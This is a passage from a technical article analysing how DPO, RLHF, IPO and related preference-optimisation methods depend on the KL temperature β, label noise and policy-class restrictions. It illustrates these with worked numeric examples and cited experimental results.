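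In the summarisation experiments with Pythia models, REBEL is most usefully compared with iterative DPO, which used the same training loop but replaced the squared loss with DPO's loss and the reward differences with binary labels. At 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% for iterative DPO and 51.7% for PPO. At 2.8 billion, the rates were 70.2% for REBEL, 63.1% for iterative DPO and 67.4% for PPO. Some of REBEL's advantage over iterative DPO may come from the labels, since a binary label discards the size of the reward gap. At 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL also moved further from the reference policy than iterative DPO did, with a KL divergence of 32.6 compared with 29.7.

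### How far this carries over to DPO

DPO's coefficient is σ(r1 − r2) − σ(β(h1 − h2)), while the squared loss has (r1 − r2) − β(h1 − h2). When both gaps are small, the slope of σ is close to its maximum of 1/4, so DPO on the policy's own pairs approximately follows (β/2)∇J. Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by expanding the loss around π_ref, where DPO resembles a squared loss. With Bradley–Terry labels, the target in that squared loss is 4p − 2, where p = σ(r1 − r2), instead of the reward gap. For gaps of 1 and 2, the targets are 0.92 and 1.52, so the first step from π_ref underweights pairs with large gaps.

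Later in training, the sigmoid's slope σ′ matters more. When the two gaps are close, the coefficient is roughly σ′(β(h1 − h2)) times their difference. The slope falls from 0.197 at a gap of 1 to 0.105 at a gap of 2, so DPO corrects the same error more weakly on pairs with larger gaps.

The choice of pairs has a larger effect. Suppose training at β = 1 has brought every implicit reward gap to 90% of the true gap, which gives the policy (0.204, 0.301, 0.494). The next table scales each direction so that the logit of C rises by 1.

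| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Weighted likelihood | −0.73 | −0.27 | 1 |
| DPO, pairs from the current policy | −0.67 | −0.33 | 1 |
| DPO, pairs from π_ref | −1.52 | 0.52 | 1 |

DPO on reference pairs still raises the logit of B, while the other methods lower it. Most of B's reference pairs are with A, so the correction that favours B over A dominates. Weighted likelihood differed most from RLHF at the first step, but now gives nearly the same gradient as RLHF because forward and reverse KL have the same curvature around π*. These differences affect the policy that DPO would return if stopped early, but not the one it converges to in the example.

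Tang and colleagues studied how fixed pairs affect the regularising part of the loss. In a toy problem with Gaussian mixtures, the squared log-ratio penalty on fixed samples had several local minima, some of them far from the reference distribution, so reducing the penalty did not always reduce the KL divergence. When they trained a 700-million-parameter summarisation model with a squared loss, the penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the policy was close to π_ref. With a small β, the policy moved further from π_ref and the relationship weakened.

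A different sampler can remove most of the distortion caused by the slope. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) mixes ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs in which one response is drawn in proportion to π exp(βh) and the other in proportion to π exp(−βh). This produces more pairs with large implicit gaps. With the right mixing proportions, a pair's frequency is proportional to π(y1) π(y2) / σ′(β(h1 − h2)), so the slope cancels. *PILAF* proves that, if prompts are also reweighted, DPO's direction is a multiple of ∇J plus a second-order error. In the last example, this sampler gives (−0.74, −0.26, 1), almost the same as RLHF. At π_ref, where h = 0, it is identical to ordinary sampling, so it cannot improve the first step.

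Shi and colleagues bound the remaining error. The bound grows with the range of the rewards and with the largest mismatch between true and implicit gaps, and they warn that online DPO may converge more slowly or diverge when either is large. In the running example, their bound on the error's coefficient falls from 10.9 at π_ref to 0.21 at the later policy. The bound is loose at the start, since the actual first step was within 2 degrees of RLHF's.

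The sampler also affects how quickly the error shrinks. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that, for a policy with a free logit for each response, uniform sampling gives linear convergence, where each step removes a roughly constant fraction of the error. Two mixed samplers give quadratic convergence, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

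Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of their sampler by training Llama-3.1-8B on labels from a reward model in place of human annotators. The sampler achieved higher reward at a lower KL divergence than the other samplers, and in iterative DPO it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%. Their theory also predicts lower statistical error from the sampler's pairs, so the savings may come partly from more informative comparisons and not only from a better gradient direction.

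## What the temperature does

The temperature β affects the gradients of the three methods differently, but it affects their shared optimum, the tilted policy π*, only through the factor exp(r/β). A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, and a small β moves probability towards the responses with the highest rewards. In the running example, π* changes as follows.

| β | (A, B, C) | Mean reward | Variance of the reward | KL from π_ref |
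|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.429, 0.315, 0.256) | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.013 |
| 2 | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) | 1.028 | 0.678 | 0.084 |
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.586 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 1.764 | 0.254 | 0.915 |
| 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.609 |

Since r and β appear only as the ratio r/β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little unless the scale of the reward is also known.

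### The two limits

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every response, so Z is close to 1 and π* is close to π_ref. The limit at small β follows from the odds of two responses:

π*(y1) / π*(y2) = (π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)) × exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β).

If y1 has the higher reward, the last factor grows without limit as β falls to zero, so the probability of the best response approaches 1. The KL divergence stays finite and approaches 1.609 here, the value for a policy that always answers C.

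If several responses share the highest reward, they keep their relative frequencies under π_ref. If B and C both had a reward of 2, the limit as β → 0 would be (0, 0.6, 0.4). But at exactly β = 0, J has no KL term, so every division of probability between B and C is optimal.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sets criteria for the limits of a trade-off parameter such as β. As β grows, the optimum should approach π_ref. As β shrinks, the strong criterion requires the optimum to approach an ideal policy that still varies its answers, while the weak criterion requires it to approach a policy that always gives the ideal policy's most likely answer. The tilted policy cannot meet the strong criterion, because its small-β limit is deterministic whenever one response has the highest reward. For example, suppose the ideal policy is proportional to exp(r), giving (0.090,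 0.245, 0.665). At β = 0.69 the tilted policy is very close to it, at (0.092, 0.236, 0.671), but reducing β further moves it away.

Hu and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a broad class of pairwise losses, including DPO, cannot improve the policy on prompts where π_ref is poor without harming it on prompts where π_ref is already ideal. This is because one β applies to every prompt. For instance, if π_ref were already (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), tilting it at β = 1 would give (0.016, 0.117, 0.867). Under J, the second policy is better than the first. The change is a fault only if the ideal policy is defined without reference to π_ref, as in *Beyond RLHF*.

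### An approximation for large β

When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is about 1 + r/β, and Z is about 1 + r̄/β, where r̄ = E_ref[r] is the reference policy's mean reward. Dividing one by the other and keeping only first-order terms gives

π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β).

To first order in 1/β, each response gains or loses probability in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. At β = 5 the approximation gives (0.430, 0.318, 0.252), close to the exact (0.429, 0.315, 0.256). At β = 1 it gives (0.150, 0.390, 0.460), which raises B's probability, although the exact optimum lowers it slightly. At β = 0.5 it gives A a probability of −0.2. The approximation is useful only when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards.

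### How fast the mean reward grows

It is easier to follow the mean reward in terms of λ = 1/β. The tilted policy then satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − log Z(λ).

As Dymetman notes, the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the mean reward under π*. Call it m(λ). Differentiating the equation gives

d log π*(y) / dλ = r(y) − m(λ).

A response therefore gains probability as β falls only while its reward is above the current mean. B has a reward of 1, so its probability rises until the mean reaches 1 at β = 2.18, where B has a probability of 0.322. At smaller values of β, B loses probability to C.

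The derivative of π*(y) itself is π*(y)(r(y) − m). Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives the growth of the mean reward:

dm/dλ = E_π*[(r − m) r] = Var_π*(r).

The mean reward grows with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*. At β = 1 the variance is 0.586, so raising 1/β from 1 to 1.1 should raise the mean by about 0.059, and the exact increase is 0.057. A variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the mean reward. The growth nearly stops once the policy gives almost all its probability to one response, because the variance is then close to zero.

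The KL divergence from π_ref equals λm − log Z, and its derivative is λ Var_π*(r). Dividing the growth of the mean reward by the growth of the KL divergence gives

dm / dKL = 1/λ = β.

At the optimum, β is the rate at which mean reward rises with KL divergence. For example, when β falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean reward rises by 0.414 and the KL divergence by 0.593, a ratio of 0.70, which lies between the two values of β.

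Close to π_ref, where β is large, the mean reward rises by much more than the KL divergence: the rise is about Var_ref(r)/β, while the KL divergence is about Var_ref(r)/(2β²). The gain in mean reward is therefore roughly √(2 Var_ref(r) · KL). At β = 5, the estimated gain is 0.125 and the exact gain is 0.127.

### Label noise as a second temperature

So far the label temperature τ has been 1. For other values, y1 beats y2 with probability σ((r1 − r2)/τ). DPO matches the policy's preference to this probability on every pair, so at the optimum β(h1 − h2) = (r1 − r2)/τ. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref exp(r/(τβ)).

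RLHF with a fitted reward has the same optimum, because the reward model recovers r/τ and KL-regularised reinforcement learning then divides it by β. RLHF on the oracle reward never uses the labels, so τ has no effect on it.

| Method, with β = 1 | Optimum, up to a constant | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, oracle reward | π_ref exp(r/β) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
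| RLHF, fitted reward | π_ref exp(r/(τβ)) | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) |
| DPO | π_ref exp(r/(τβ)) | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) |

The mismatch lowers J, computed with the oracle reward at β = 1, by 0.179 at τ = 0.5 and by 0.082 at τ = 2. A developer who knew τ could remove the mismatch by training with β/τ instead of β. But τ cannot be determined from the labels alone, because rewards of (0, 1, 2) with τ = 1 and rewards of (0, 2, 4) with τ = 2 produce exactly the same comparisons. Preference data determine rewards only relative to the label noise, so a β tuned on one group of annotators may give a different policy with another group.

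DPO and RLHF with a fitted reward have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* for any preference probabilities, as long as the loss for fitting the reward has a minimum. Errors in the fitted reward then affect both methods in the same way.

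Label noise can also vary within a dataset. If people agree about a factual error but disagree about style, a single β gives each kind of comparison a different effective temperature. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate β to each pair. Language models estimate the size of the quality gap and their confidence in it, and a formula turns the product of the two into a β between 0.03 and 0.3. Pairs with clear, large gaps get the largest values, because He and colleagues want those pairs to have more influence and describe a small β as keeping the policy closer to π_ref.

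The effect is reversed at the population optimum. Take two responses that π_ref produces equally often, with a reward gap of 1. The DPO gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap starts at β(0.731 − 0.5), which is 0.069 for β = 0.3 and 0.0069 for β = 0.03. The policy starts to move ten times as fast with the larger β, but its final log-ratio gap is 3.3, compared with 33 for the smaller β. The description is therefore accurate only for a short training run that stops before the policy converges. Using different values of β within one prompt also creates a conflict. Suppose the reward gap is 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, with β = 1 for both pairs but β = 0.5 for A against C. Fitting the labels would require log-ratio gaps of 1, 1 and 4, but the last gap must be the sum of the other two. The optimum is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

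The experiments give the method little support. He et al. trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured their length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The best version of their method beat DPO with a tuned global β on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, and lost on the other two, by 1.34 and 0.61 points. They chose the best version from many configurations using the same benchmark, so the comparison favours their method. Their default configuration was slightly worse than tuned DPO on all three models where they report it.

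### Splitting β in two

Efficient exact optimisation (EXO), Ji and colleagues' method, uses the same two temperatures as their generalised DPO. The temperature β_r divides the reward, and β_π multiplies the policy's log-ratio. EXO applies the KL-regularised objective with temperature β_r to a modified policy proportional to π_ref exp(β_π h), rather than to the trained policy.

The best modified policy is the tilted policy at temperature β_r, proportional to π_ref exp(r/β_r). Matching the exponents gives β_π h = r/β_r plus a constant, so h = r/(β_π β_r) plus a constant. If the policy class is unrestricted, the optimal trained policy therefore depends on the two temperatures only through their product, β_π β_r. For example, with β_r = 1 and β_π = 0.5, the modified policy is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and the trained policy is (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). Swapping the two values gives the same trained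 policy.

DPO corresponds to β_r = 1 and β_π = β, and PPO corresponds to β_r = β and β_π = 1. The product rule is the same as the rule for noisy labels. For two responses, EXO's soft label is σ((r1 − r2)/β_r), so β_r is a label temperature that the developer chooses.

The rule helps interpret comparisons between methods. For summarisation with a reward model, Ji and colleagues used β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1 for both EXO and their generalised DPO, so both had a target temperature of 0.05. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to those of the supervised model 88.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for generalised DPO. The two methods have the same unrestricted optimum, so the difference must come from the model class, finite samples or optimisation. PPO reached 77.0%, but the software Ji and colleagues adapted for it has a default β of 0.1. If they kept that default, PPO also had a different target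 policy.

### Other quantities with the same name or symbol

Azar and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient β, and Hu and colleagues write λ. The notation in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) is more confusing because its β is the inverse of the one used here. The tilted policy there is proportional to π_ref exp(βr), so β = 0 gives the reference policy and a very large β gives the highest-reward response.

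Wang and colleagues also raise π_ref to a power α before tilting it, which is close to what the decoding temperature T does. During generation, the software divides the next-token logits by T. For a one-token response, this raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalises, regardless of the reward. In the running example, decoding the reference policy at T = 0.5 gives (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). The mean reward falls from 0.70 to 0.45 because a low decoding temperature favours the policy's most probable answer, which here is the worst one.

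Decoding a trained policy at a lower temperature sharpens both π_ref and the reward factor, while a smaller β sharpens only the reward factor. Starting from the tilted policy at β = 1, decoding at T = 0.5 gives (0.081, 0.215, 0.705), whereas halving β gives (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). Evaluations that decode at a lower temperature can therefore mix the two effects. Ji and colleagues, for instance, used a decoding temperature of 0.8 in all their experiments.

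### Labels without noise

The product τβ also explains the best-known weakness of DPO. If the better response always wins, τ is zero, so τβ is zero for every β. Azar and colleagues argue directly from the loss. When y1 always beats y2, the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(β(h1 − h2)), which keeps falling as the gap h1 − h2 grows and has no minimum at a finite gap. Training therefore drives the probability of y2 towards zero whatever the value of β.

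With noise-free labels in the running example, DPO moves towards (0, 0, 1) at β = 0.1, 1 and 100. Its loss in J at β = 1 approaches 0.637. RLHF on the oracle reward reaches (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) at β = 1, because the rewards are bounded. If no two rewards differ by more than R, the KL penalty limits the change in the odds between any two responses to a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 5, this factor is 1.49.

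RLHF on a fitted reward has no such protection in principle, because an unrestricted reward model would also fit noise-free labels with infinite reward gaps. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust than DPO in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

Early stopping gives DPO a similar protection and restores some of the influence of β. Suppose training stops when the policy's implied preference for the winner reaches 99%. Then β(h_w − h_l) = log 99 = 4.6, so the log-ratio gap h_w − h_l is 4.6 at β = 1 but 46 at β = 0.1. The labels in the 2023 sentiment experiment were noise-free, so DPO's population optimum was the same at all four values of β. The differences between those runs came from finite data and from where training stopped.

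A small dataset can have the same effect even if the true labels are noisy. If y1 beats y2 in 80% of comparisons, it wins all of the first three 51% of the time, and an unrestricted policy fitted to those three would then give y2 zero probability. Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, which makes every pair look noise-free. With unlimited comparisons, only truly deterministic labels remain a problem.

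Softening the labels is one remedy. Ji and colleagues replace labels of 1 and 0 with 0.999 and 0.001 in the preference version of EXO, because its loss would otherwise be infinite. The best gap on a noise-free pair is then log(999)/β ≈ 6.9/β, which is finite and depends on β, although the choice of 0.999 is arbitrary.

### How IPO restores the role of β

Azar and colleagues change the objective instead. Their identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the ordinary win rate against π_ref minus a KL penalty. Its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(W/β), where W(y) is again the average probability that y beats a response from π_ref. Since W lies between 0 and 1, the labels cannot make the reward infinite, and a large β keeps the policy close to π_ref.

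IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It minimises a squared loss on labelled pairs:

L_IPO(π) = E[(h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2β))²].

For a fixed pair, the target gap h1 − h2 is 1/(2β) when y1 wins and −1/(2β) when it loses. If y1 wins with probability p, the average target is (p − 1/2)/β. When both responses come independently from π_ref, the least-squares solution averages these targets over each response's opponents, which gives h(y) = W(y)/β plus a constant. On a noise-free pair, DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, while IPO's loss starts rising once the gap exceeds 1/(2β).

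Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that π_ref produces equally often, where the first always beats the second. The first has W = 3/4, because it beats the second and draws against itself, and the second has W = 1/4. IPO therefore gives the first a probability of σ(0.5/β), while DPO gives it a probability of 1.

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
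| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |

DPO and IPO were also trained on three responses, with one label for each pair and a consistent ranking. The policies had one free logit per response and trained for 18,000 steps, with ten repetitions per setting. DPO converged to the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

IPO has drawbacks in the oracle setting. When labels do follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO's optimum is not π*, and it depends on the pair distribution because W is an average over opponents. β also has a different scale in IPO. At β = 1, IPO gives (0.427, 0.317, 0.256) in the running example, almost the same as the tilted policy at β = 5, so comparing DPO and IPO at the same β is not a fair test of either.

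Another experiment by Azar and colleagues is less convincing evidence about the objectives. It compares four responses, and the preferences among them include a cycle. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, they found that IPO chose the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attributed the difference to the 99% win rate. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, DPO would also choose the fourth. At DPO's optimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average true win rate, so DPO ranks the responses by those averages, which are 69% for the fourth and 50% for the first. The reported difference must come from how the data were sampled or from incomplete optimisation.

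### What sweeps over β have found

At the optimum, the mean oracle reward never falls as β decreases. If a sweep measured this reward and every run reached its optimum, the smallest β would therefore score highest or tie. If an intermediate β scores best, that is a sign of something outside the idealised setting, such as limited data, unstable optimisation or an evaluation that differs from the training reward.

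Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran the first detailed temperature sweep, now mainly of historical interest, in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 preference pairs, then measured each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 and how often it gave the better of two validation responses the higher probability.

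| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: better response more likely | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: better response more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

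The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both models. With about 800 test prompts, the sampling error of a win rate near 15% is over one point, so the exact best value is uncertain, though the collapse of Tulu 2 at 0.005 is clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small β causes extreme changes in the probabilities of some tokens. They also found that DPO beat ORPO, a method without a reference policy, only with a well-chosen β, so published rankings of methods can depend on β.

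The accuracy columns are consistent with the formula for π*, under which the log-odds of two responses are their log-odds under π_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. In the running example, π_ref produces A more often than C, and π* makes C more likely than A only if β is below 2.18. At β = 5, the implicit rewards are all in the right order, but A is still the most common answer. Similarly, in the validation results at β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly.

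A newer sweep comes closer to the idealised prediction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO with a proxy judge labelling the pairs and a separate "gold" judge standing in for true quality. The highest gold rating, 1,122 Elo points, came at the smallest β tested, 0.002, compared with 357 at β = 0.1, though the ratings did not rise with every reduction in β between the two. Since the gold ratings rose as well, the gains at small β did not come only from exploiting errors in the proxy judge. The KL estimates are smoothed, so the experiment does not establish how far the policy can safely move.

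Other recent sweeps cover too narrow a range to locate an optimum. *DiffCoT* (2026), which uses a DPO loss to train step-by-step reasoning, tested values from 0.05 to 0.2 and found 0.1 best. In one test, accuracy was 76.9% at 0.1 and between 74.7% and 76.5% at the other values. The global sweep by He and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the best value differed between models. None of these values is as small as the best ones in the other two studies.

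Noisy labels can reverse the pattern. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model created preference pairs by judging its own answers, often without being able to tell good from bad. With β = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best run, with β = 5, solved 13.56%, still less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With unlimited comparisons, a large β would not be necessary, because purely random labels have p = 1/2 on every pair and DPO's population optimum is then π_ref at every β. The harm at small β is more likely to come from finite data, where a single random label looks like a certain preference. The best run also had its own learning rate and number of epochs, so the gain may not come from β alone.

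*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents trained on separate sets of preferences. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced disagreement among the agents from 93.9% to 72.5%, while adding preference pairs shared by the whole team reduced it to 34.5%. The paper concludes that DPO's objective causes the excessive disagreement and that raising β only reduces it. The shared pairs did help more than the larger β, but disagreement was still falling at the largest value tested, so the results do not rule out that a larger β would have solved the problem.

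In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tested values are smaller still. *AGPO* (2026) compared KL coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 in training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3%. Removing the penalty was therefore slightly better, but performance without it declined when training continued for hundreds of steps. These values are too close to zero to test how β affects the optimum. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000), and the tilted policy gives practically no wrong answers to any problem that π_ref can sometimes solve. The differences in accuracy must therefore reflect how the penalty affects training, or how well the model generalises to new problems.

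## When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

If the policy class contains π*, all three methods reach it under the conditions set out above. Otherwise, each returns the policy in the class that is nearest to π* by a different measure. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π || π*), and correctly weighted maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, KL(π* || π). DPO minimises the binary KL between the oracle's preferences and the policy's, averaged over the pair distribution.

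### Three nearest policies in one example

Suppose the model in the running example has a single parameter θ, which multiplies the odds of {B, C} against A by e^θ. B and C keep their reference ratio of 3 to 2, so the available policies are proportional to (0.5, 0.3e^θ, 0.2e^θ) and π(A) = 1/(1 + e^θ). The tilted policy at β = 1 is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which no value of θ can produce because C is more likely than B.

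For weighted likelihood, the part of the forward KL that depends on θ is

−π*(A) log π(A) − (1 − π*(A)) log(1 − π(A)).

This is smallest when π(A) = π*(A) = 0.179, so e^θ = 0.821/0.179 and θ = 1.523.

For RLHF, the ratio of B to C is fixed, so the average reward of a response from {B, C} is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The problem therefore reduces to two options with rewards of 0 and 1.4, each with a reference probability of one half. The formula for the tilted policy gives θ = 1.4/β, so π(A) = 0.198 when β = 1.

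For DPO, B and C have the same log-ratio, so for every θ the model predicts that each beats the other with probability 1/2. It also predicts that each beats A with probability σ(βθ). The true probabilities of beating A are 0.731 for B and 0.881 for C, and reference sampling produces A–B and A–C pairs in the ratio 3 to 2. The best single prediction is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.791, so βθ = log(0.791/0.209) = 1.331. At β = 1, π(A) = 0.209.

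| Method | θ | (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DPO loss above its unrestricted minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood | 1.523 | (0.179, 0.493, 0.328) | 0.0996 | 0.1011 | 0.0234 |
| RLHF | 1.400 | (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) | 0.1007 | 0.1000 | 0.0221 |
| DPO | 1.331 | (0.209, 0.475, 0.316) | 0.1024 | 0.1003 | 0.0219 |

Each method has the lowest value in the column it minimises. At β = 1 the reverse KL equals the loss in J, so the restricted class lowers J by at least 0.100, and the choice of method lowers it by at most a further 0.0011. DPO comes closer to RLHF than weighted likelihood does.

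At β = 1, all three methods average the reward gaps of 1 and 2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but on different scales. RLHF averages the gaps themselves. Weighted likelihood averages exp(1) and exp(2) and takes the logarithm, which gives the larger gap more influence. DPO averages σ(1) and σ(2) and applies the inverse of σ, which gives the larger gap less influence because win probabilities level off as the gap grows.

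The temperature changes the result for weighted likelihood but not for DPO. The next table shows βθ, the implicit reward gap between {B, C} and A.

| β | Weighted likelihood | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.908 | 1.400 | 1.331 |
| 1 | 1.523 | 1.400 | 1.331 |
| 5 | 1.424 | 1.400 | 1.331 |
| 10 | 1.412 | 1.400 | 1.331 |

Weighted likelihood applies the exponential to r/β. When β is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line over the range of r/β, so the average is close to RLHF's. DPO applies σ to r/τ, so raising β does not change the labels. A larger τ makes the labels noisier, which would bring DPO closer to RLHF. At τ = 5, the fitted gap multiplied by τ is 1.397.

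### DPO's answer depends on which pairs are compared

In the restricted class, DPO's optimum depends on how often each pair is compared, which it did not when π* was in the class. If annotators compare only A with B, DPO at β = 1 fits θ = 1, and if they compare only A with C, it fits θ = 2. The resulting policies have J values 0.015 and 0.022 below that of the best policy in the class, while DPO with reference pairs is only 0.0004 below.

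Gopalan and colleagues call this misspecification, the statistical term for fitting a model that cannot reproduce the distribution behind the data. Their example shows that misspecification can make a policy worse than the one it started from. Three responses y1, y2 and y3 have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model's policies are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so raising the probability of y1 always lowers the probability of y2, the best response.

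Now suppose nearly all comparisons are between y1 and y3. The better response, y1, wins 73.1% of them, and DPO can match that only by raising θ. Fitting this pair alone gives βθ = 1. The policy then prefers the second-best response to the best one, and its average reward falls below the reference policy's. At β = 1:

| Method and pairs | θ | (y1, y2, y3) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 2.00 |
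| DPO, only y1 with y3 | 1 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 |
| DPO, only y1 with y2 | −0.5 | (0.186, 0.506, 0.307) | 2.20 |
| RLHF, oracle reward | −1.00 | (0.091, 0.664, 0.245) | 2.42 |

RLHF with the oracle reward cannot produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy. The reference policy is in the class, so the maximum of J is at least J(π_ref). The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy and never negative, so a policy that maximizes J must have an average reward at least as high as the reference policy's.

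Gopalan and colleagues use a linear approximation around π_ref in their general analysis, which is accurate for large β. In this example the log-ratio gaps are exactly linear in θ, so DPO moves the wrong way at every β. The failure does not come from scarce data, poor optimisation or a response that the reference policy rarely gives.

However, the example requires one pair to be compared much more often than the others. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when y1 with y3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons between different responses. Independent sampling from the reference policy would make that share one third. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using DPO on preference datasets from other sources than on pairs sampled from its own reference policy.

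### A proposed repair

To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the DPO loss to represent the part of the reward that the policy class cannot. It gives each response y an auxiliary value δ(y) and replaces the implicit reward βh(y) with βh(y) + δ(y). Without a constraint, δ could fit all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged.

Near π_ref, RLHF's best policy in the class depends on the reward only through the reward's covariances with the score s, the gradient of log π with respect to the parameters. Adding δ to the reward therefore leaves this policy approximately unchanged if E_ref[δ s] = 0. AuxDPO uses this condition as its constraint on δ.

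In the running example, we can set δ(A) = 0, and the constraint becomes 0.6 δ(B) + 0.4 δ(C) = 0. Matching both true gaps requires βθ + δ(B) = 1 and βθ + δ(C) = 2. The solution is δ(B) = −0.4, δ(C) = 0.6 and βθ = 1.4, which is RLHF's answer. The extended model fits every pair exactly, so pair frequencies no longer affect the solution, provided the comparisons connect all three responses.

In the example with y1, y2 and y3, AuxDPO gives βθ = −0.5 at every β. This removes the reversal, but RLHF gives −1.00 at β = 1 and −0.53 at β = 10. AuxDPO matches RLHF exactly only in the limit of large β, as in the paper's theorem, and most practical values of β are small. Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the reward, so the size of the error in real training is unknown.

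With finite data, AuxDPO has two auxiliary values per training pair and replaces the constraint with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

| Training | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP, a variant of DPO | 32.6% | 48.3% |
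| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are large, but they do not show that AuxDPO works for the reason given. These runs updated all the model's parameters, so the policy class was as flexible as the architecture allows. The auxiliary values may also help by absorbing noisy labels that the policy would otherwise memorise, which would be a finite-data effect. A direct test would vary the pair frequencies and measure J under a known reward.

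### Which model is too small?

RLHF did well in these examples because it used the true reward. In practice it fits a reward model, which may also be too restricted. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when the policy model, the reward model, both or neither are too restricted, assuming Bradley–Terry labels, unlimited pairs from the reference policy and exact optimisation.

| Reward class contains r | Policy class contains π* | Result, measured by J |
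|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| yes | no | RLHF is the best in its class, and DPO can be worse |
| no | yes | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF can be worse |
| no | no, but the classes match | RLHF and DPO return the same policy |
| no | no, and one class contains the other | either can win |

The example in which only the policy class is too small has three responses with rewards r, r and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The policies again have the form (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so the two good responses cannot both gain probability relative to the bad one. By symmetry, DPO stays at θ = 0 for every r and β, so the bad response keeps a probability of one third.

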